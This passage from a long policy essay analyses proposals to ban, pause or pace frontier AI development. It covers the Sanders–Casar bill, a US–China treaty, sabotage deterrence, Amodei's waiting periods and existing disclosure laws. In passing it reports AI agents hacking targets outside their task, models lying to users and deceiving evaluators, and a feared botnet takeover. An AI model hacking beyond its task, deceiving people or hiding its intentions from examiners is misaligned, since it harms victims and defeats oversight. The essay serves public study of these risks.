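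The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants it at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1". Even if a more supportive Congress passed the bill, President Trump could veto it. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard, but the bill requires it.

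### Is a present model already illegal?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced their bill. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release at introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

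OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the two men announced their plan, which makes it a convenient test case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The early definition would cover a system that matches people at most cognitive work, so under that definition Brockman would have come close to admitting that the model was prohibited.

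Under the later definition, the answer depends on which people Astra has to outperform. Most adults can't program, prove theorems or translate between dozens of languages, so a frontier model may well outperform the average person in most domains people would list. But models designed poor evaluations for METR, which suggests that they don't outperform the best specialists in every domain. The department would also have to decide which domains count, because a list made up mainly of examinations would favour the model, while one made up of year-long projects would favour people.

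Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Experts would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and from how well society could defend itself. A model might then become illegal without changing, because hospitals and power companies had neglected their security.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Read literally, the ban on deception could cover nearly every chatbot in use, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. Officials would have to decide how much deception to allow, and that decision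 would matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

Counting operations is cruder but much easier to enforce. The bill's threshold for the pause is ten times the treaty's main limit, so companies could keep training models the size of R1. The head of the department could adjust the threshold every year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, keeping the permitted abilities the same would mean cutting the threshold by two thirds each time.

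### How far governments have come

Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI as a race that the United States was winning and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, so an official who holds this view has little reason to accept it.

Later that week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

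Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may train. Both resemble the first step in the staged version of the MIRI plan, which starts with openness and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political support grows. Two governments can use an incident channel even if they disagree about superintelligence, because neither wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack. The next step would be harder. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

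### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Governments that can't agree on inspections might still deter one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain control of a dominant AI. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would expect to win by racing. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep a crisis under control, it suggests that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

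The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. A state got 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides held back, 2 if both raced and 0 for holding back while its rival raced. Suppose a state that holds back can try to sabotage a lone racer and succeeds with probability v. If the sabotage works, the racer gets 1, because it has wasted its money, and the other state gets 3. If both states race, neither sabotages the other.

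Racing alone is now worth v + 4(1 − v), or 4 − 3v. This is less than 3 if v is above one third. Holding back against a racer is worth 3v, more than the 2 from joining the race if v is above two thirds. Sabotage that works more than two thirds of the time therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Between one third and two thirds, the game is a stag hunt, and each state holds back only if it trusts the other to. Below one third, the prisoner's dilemma remains. The exact fractions depend on invented payoffs, but the example shows that deterrence needs fairly reliable sabotage.

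Sabotage might be reliable for now, but it would become less so as training came to need less hardware. The model also leaves out retaliation, which could make sabotage far more damaging than the race it prevents. No test shows when an ordinary research project has become a bid for dominance, so a frightened government might strike too early. A treaty would at least define what everyone may build. But rivals could use deterrence without trusting each other or agreeing on a text, even while they negotiated one. The MIRI treaty also keeps sabotage as a last resort, so the two approaches differ mostly in how much happens before anyone considers an attack.

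### How much a ban would have to watch

Many critics think better algorithms would defeat any limit on computation. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the bill's threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, this unmonitored cluster could train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today in less than three years. If limits on research slowed the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, it would take more than seven years.

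The treaty would restrict research and let the coalition lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. But each reduction would bring more people under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their plan therefore depends on the research limits, which are the hardest part to verify.

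Critics of a long ban conclude that it would end in something like a global police state, because nothing less could stop everyone with a computer and a good idea. They point out that governments haven't even managed to get rid of tax havens, and AGI would be worth far more to a country that broke the ban. The comparison isn't exact, since powerful countries tolerate tax havens partly because nobody expects them to be deadly. But the critics are right that a longer ban would need more surveillance. For a few years, inspectors could concentrate on data centres, chip factories and thousands of researchers. A fifty-year ban might require them to watch almost everyone, unless research had really stopped.

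Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, they think one to ten people might control it. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. To limit abuse, they would keep the inspectors' powers narrow and have several countries oversee the inspectors. This is a good answer to someone who would let the race continue, but it is less persuasive to someone who wants strict domestic regulation of AI companies, which might prevent that concentration of power with much less surveillance.

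### Exemptions and war

A government might sign the treaty and secretly exempt its own military. Scher and colleagues list secret state projects by members among the main threats to the treaty. The same limits would apply to the United States and China, so unlike the nuclear powers, they could not keep what they denied to others. But they would have more say than anyone else over inspections and policy. A country such as India or France might reasonably ask who would oversee the inspectors, especially since the Council decides which other countries to admit to its discussions.

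Enforcement could also lead to war. A coalition led by both the United States and China would have enormous economic power over most outsiders, so it would rarely need force. That is less true of Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and long experience of sanctions. If Russia refused to stop, the coalition would have to choose between risking nuclear war and risking a Russian superintelligence. People who put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10% might accept some risk of war to prevent it, while those who put it at 0.1% would find that appalling. Governments would have to roughly agree on how dangerous AI is before any of them could make a credible threat.

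### How a ban would end

Some people who might accept a short pause fear that it would never end. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months. Its parliament voted that summer to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023. A pause on AI might also last. If governments required proof that a new system was safe, developers might never be able to provide it, because a capable AI could hide its intentions from its examiners. Politicians might also keep extending the pause because they feared the sudden jump in abilities that could follow when it ended.

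A permanent ban would deprive people of all the medicine and wealth that AGI might have brought them, and Scher and colleagues don't want one. They would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and broadly agreed that their methods worked, and once governments could control misuse. They plan for a long halt because they think leaders could shorten it if the work went well. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

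The treaty's voting rules make an early end less likely than this suggests. Since the Council needs consensus to change anything, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force after the other was satisfied, and whichever was further behind would have an obvious reason to do so. The American bill has a similar problem, because its pause ends only when the new department has all its staff. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders, or a Congress that refused to pay for them, could prolong the pause without voting to extend it.

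An expiry date would solve this, and Bach wanted one in every new law. If a treaty lapsed after ten years unless both governments renewed it, neither could extend the ban alone. But either government could end the ban by refusing to renew it, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan unrelated to AI, and laboratories could then resume work even if nobody had learned to build AGI safely.

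## Rules that govern how AGI is built

If a ban lapsed or never came into force, developers would keep building towards AGI under their governments' other rules. Such rules change how AGI is built, and they succeed if developers take better precautions, even if they don't delay AGI.

One badly built AGI could harm everyone, so these rules do the most good when they reduce the risk from the least careful developer. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 26%. A law that halved the risk from each of the four careful developers would lower this to 23%, compared with 17% for a law that halved only the fifth developer's risk.

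### Why Amodei wants a slower pace

Amodei asked for steadily stricter rules during 2026. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had until then campaigned mostly for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. He argued that a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and a regulator that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

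In September, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

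Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

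Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting, employee-like access who check whether the company does what it promises, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. They would need their governments' help, since competition law often forbids rivals to hold back a product together. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would do the same.

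In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. The first reason counts only against a pause that authoritarian states don't join. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a treaty mostly about whether governments could verify compliance. Otherwise, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his belief that developers can make it safe, which Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain.

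Amodei explains how a careful company might influence careless ones, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This could well work on companies that compete for the same engineers. It would have little effect on a military laboratory, or on a company whose staff don't care about safety. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

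### Five principles for a law

The November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles.

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and not only before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, internal use or training.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
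4. Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Regulators can block training or deployment if a model's abilities pass set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The first two principles extend the June proposal to cover work inside the laboratory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, before training starts, companies would have to assess a model's alignment, how well they can monitor it, and their security. A law covering only released models would apply too late if a model did its most dangerous work while its developer was still using it privately.

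The fifth principle comes close to the pause that Amodei rejects. If alignment research stalled while models kept improving, regulators could stop a company from training its next model until the research caught up. Such a halt would depend on evidence about safety instead of a date. Its strictness would depend on who set the thresholds and how they measured progress. Genewein and colleagues recommend quantitatively tracking how far AI has automated AI research, which they consider a fairly modest step that could greatly improve forecasts. Regulators would need such measurements to apply either of the last two principles.

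Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Liability gives a company a reason to do more than the minimum when it knows of a danger the rules don't cover. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

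### How a waiting period would slow the loop

Rodriguez points out that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to check a model before it is used to develop the next one. A waiting period would delay that use by a fixed time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days and may lengthen it.

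Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation. In two years, it builds about six generations (730 ÷ 120). If it waits 90 days after each one and does no research during the wait, each cycle takes 210 days and it builds about three and a half. The table shows how many generations fit into two years as AI speeds up building.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
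|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 24.3 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 73.0 | 30.4 | 10.4 | 7.3 |

The wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. The proposed law's 90-day wait limits a company to about eight generations in two years, however quickly it can build. Anthropic's present 14-day wait allows up to 52. Reviewers who need a month to check each generation could therefore keep up under the proposed law, but not under Anthropic's rule.

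In practice, research would continue during the wait, because people could keep working with the previous model. If they worked at half their usual speed, they would do 45 days' worth of research in a 90-day wait, and the cycle would take 165 days instead of 210. The company would then build 4.4 generations in two years. If the previous model were almost as useful as the new one, the wait would hardly slow the company.

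A company could also make each generation a bigger improvement on the last and so make the same progress in fewer generations. Or it could make many small improvements and claim that none was large enough to trigger the wait. Ten improvements of 5% each compound to about 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. A law could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed a wait.

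The wait also doesn't require a model to pass any test. Unless regulators used their other powers, a model that worried its evaluators on day 89 could start building its successor on day 91. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's rule lets the new model do safety and security work straight away. Because safety research can also make models more capable, somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to do so.

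One reason Anthropic's wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law may be that its rivals aren't waiting. In the example, 14-day waits take up about two and a half months of the two years, and 90-day waits take up about ten months. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. A company that waited 90 days on its own would probably fall behind, but a law would make its American rivals wait too.

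### The rules governments have already made

Existing rules mostly require developers to disclose risks, and only the European rules give a regulator broad power over the models themselves.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Effect on the least careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test large models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Potentially strong, if it offers models in the EU |
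| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | Must have a policy, but may choose a weak one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports of incidents | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclose safety procedures, tests and incidents | Mainly makes its conduct more visible |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls and outside audits | None if it breaks its promise |

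Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, summarise their training data and have a policy on copyright. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

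The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the European act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the act if they offer their models in Europe. But the act exempts military systems, and a developer that uses a model only in its own laboratory can largely avoid the act's duties. The act is therefore weakest at the stage that Amodei's waiting period is meant to cover.

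California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

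New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. An earlier version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and Californian laws as laws that make developers disclose what they do. Anthropic supported all three.

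Disclosure can make a careless developer behave better if customers, investors or journalists react to what they learn. But it can also make a careful developer behave worse. California punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include both companies known for caution and some with weaker reputations. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Amodei welcomed it but, InfoCom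 reports, argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises.

### Whether developers have changed their conduct

Companies now publish more about their risks, but it is hard to tell how much their practices have changed. Mowshowitz finds the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google useful because they often contain things that embarrass the companies, but he doubts that a law could stop Meta or xAI from writing an empty report if they wanted to. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law, SB 53, and kept a separate policy of its own. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law requires a company to explain changes to its framework but doesn't forbid it to lower its standards.

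Disclosure has also been patchy. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies the previous May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay may not have broken any law. SB 53 mainly requires developers to report incidents that cause death or injury or reveal a much higher risk of catastrophe, and the reports go to state officials, not the public. This narrow definition leaves out near misses that other developers could learn from.

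Outside evaluation provides better evidence of changed conduct. Anthropic had set itself a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then investigated the claim inside the company and estimated that progress had roughly doubled. Constantin reports that Anthropic has since said it meets the threshold, which under its own policy calls for stronger security and closer monitoring. The models may have improved in the meantime, but METR's investigation at least made the change harder for Anthropic to ignore.

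No law required that visit, and the company was one of those most willing to allow it. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. A law could give evaluators the right to see such secrets and punish them for leaking anything, as banking laws do with supervisors. It would make the most difference at companies that would never let evaluators in voluntarily.

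### Are the rules too weak?

Supporters of a ban think Amodei's proposed law would let the most dangerous work continue. Casar repeated in November that governments must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and promoted the bill he and Sanders had introduced. Common Dreams (2026) also quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI, who says nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

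Yoon is probably right about a 14-day wait but less clearly right about a 90-day one. With a 90-day wait, a company that learned to build a generation in 30 days would still produce only about six in two years, as many as in the example without any wait. This objection to Yoon holds only if each generation improves by about as much as before and the previous model is much less useful for research. The power to block training could make up for these gaps if regulators were willing to use it against a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

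Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They say companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

Tests do catch some mistakes, such as giving a model internet access that it shouldn't have. A regulator could refuse approval whenever the tests were inconclusive, but for the most capable models they might always be inconclusive, and the law would then amount to a ban. If regulators instead approved every model they couldn't prove dangerous, Westover and Sheffield's fear would come true. Amodei's outline therefore needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof, which Bengio would put on the developer.

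Some people support Amodei's measures as preparation for stricter ones. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan are unsure how great the danger is, so they favour steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Evaluators and better measurements fit that description well, but a 90-day wait could delay useful medicines as well as dangerous models.

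### Do the rules favour the companies that help write them?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and secure data centres, so expensive rules may protect them from smaller competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Scientific American reports similar suspicions about Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, which came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

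Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, likes many of Amodei's proposals but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. The draft would also have let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei calls for nearly the opposite in his essay, and he has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

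Exempting companies far from the frontier reduces the risk that the rules will drive out small competitors. The few companies that could build AGI are mostly large already, and a waiting period sets the leader back at least as much as anyone else. Amodei's motives also don't determine whether his rules are good. A company may profit from a law that makes everyone safer, as DuPont did from the ban on CFCs once it had substitutes to sell.

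AI companies could instead capture their regulator through its need for expertise. OpenAI has published a plan that would make a strengthened federal centre the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for not stating the prerequisites of the obligations it lists, which have to be met in sequence. A government can't enforce a test until it has people who know how to run it. If it passes the law before hiring them, it will probably have to borrow its tests and many of its testers from the companies.

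### Developers outside the rules

American law can't make DeepSeek wait 90 days. According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. Amodei replies that the US can combine strict rules at home with stronger export controls. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end its remote access to data centres, and have American companies guard their models and algorithms better. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on export controls: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

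Whether this is enough depends on how much the rules would shrink the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait after each generation delayed a company by about ten months over two years. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, that delay would erase most or all of the lead. If export controls slowed them as much as the wait slowed American companies, the lead would stay the same. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the performance gap that Abiri described shrank while the United States was restricting chip sales. But those restrictions had many exceptions, and the wait would delay companies by much less than ten months if they continued their research during it.

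The European act applies to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, even if the models are free. It exempts developers of open-weight models from some paperwork, unless the models pose a systemic risk. Some capable models still fall below the regulatory thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 was below both the European and the Californian thresholds, though the European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

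A waiting period can't apply to an open-weight model after its release, because anyone who downloads it can start using it to build a better one. A country could require tests and a wait before publication, but only for developers in its jurisdiction. If the best open-weight models keep trailing the closed ones, rules for frontier companies would govern the first AGI and give everyone else some time to prepare for later ones. Amodei hopes to use well-built AI for defence, which would require careful developers to stay ahead.

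An agreement with China to adopt the same waiting period would do more than export controls to protect careful developers, and Amodei's September plan includes trying to secure such cooperation. But a wait is harder to verify than a halt, because the model could legally go on serving customers during the wait. Inspectors would need access to each country's leading laboratories to know what else the laboratories were using the model for.
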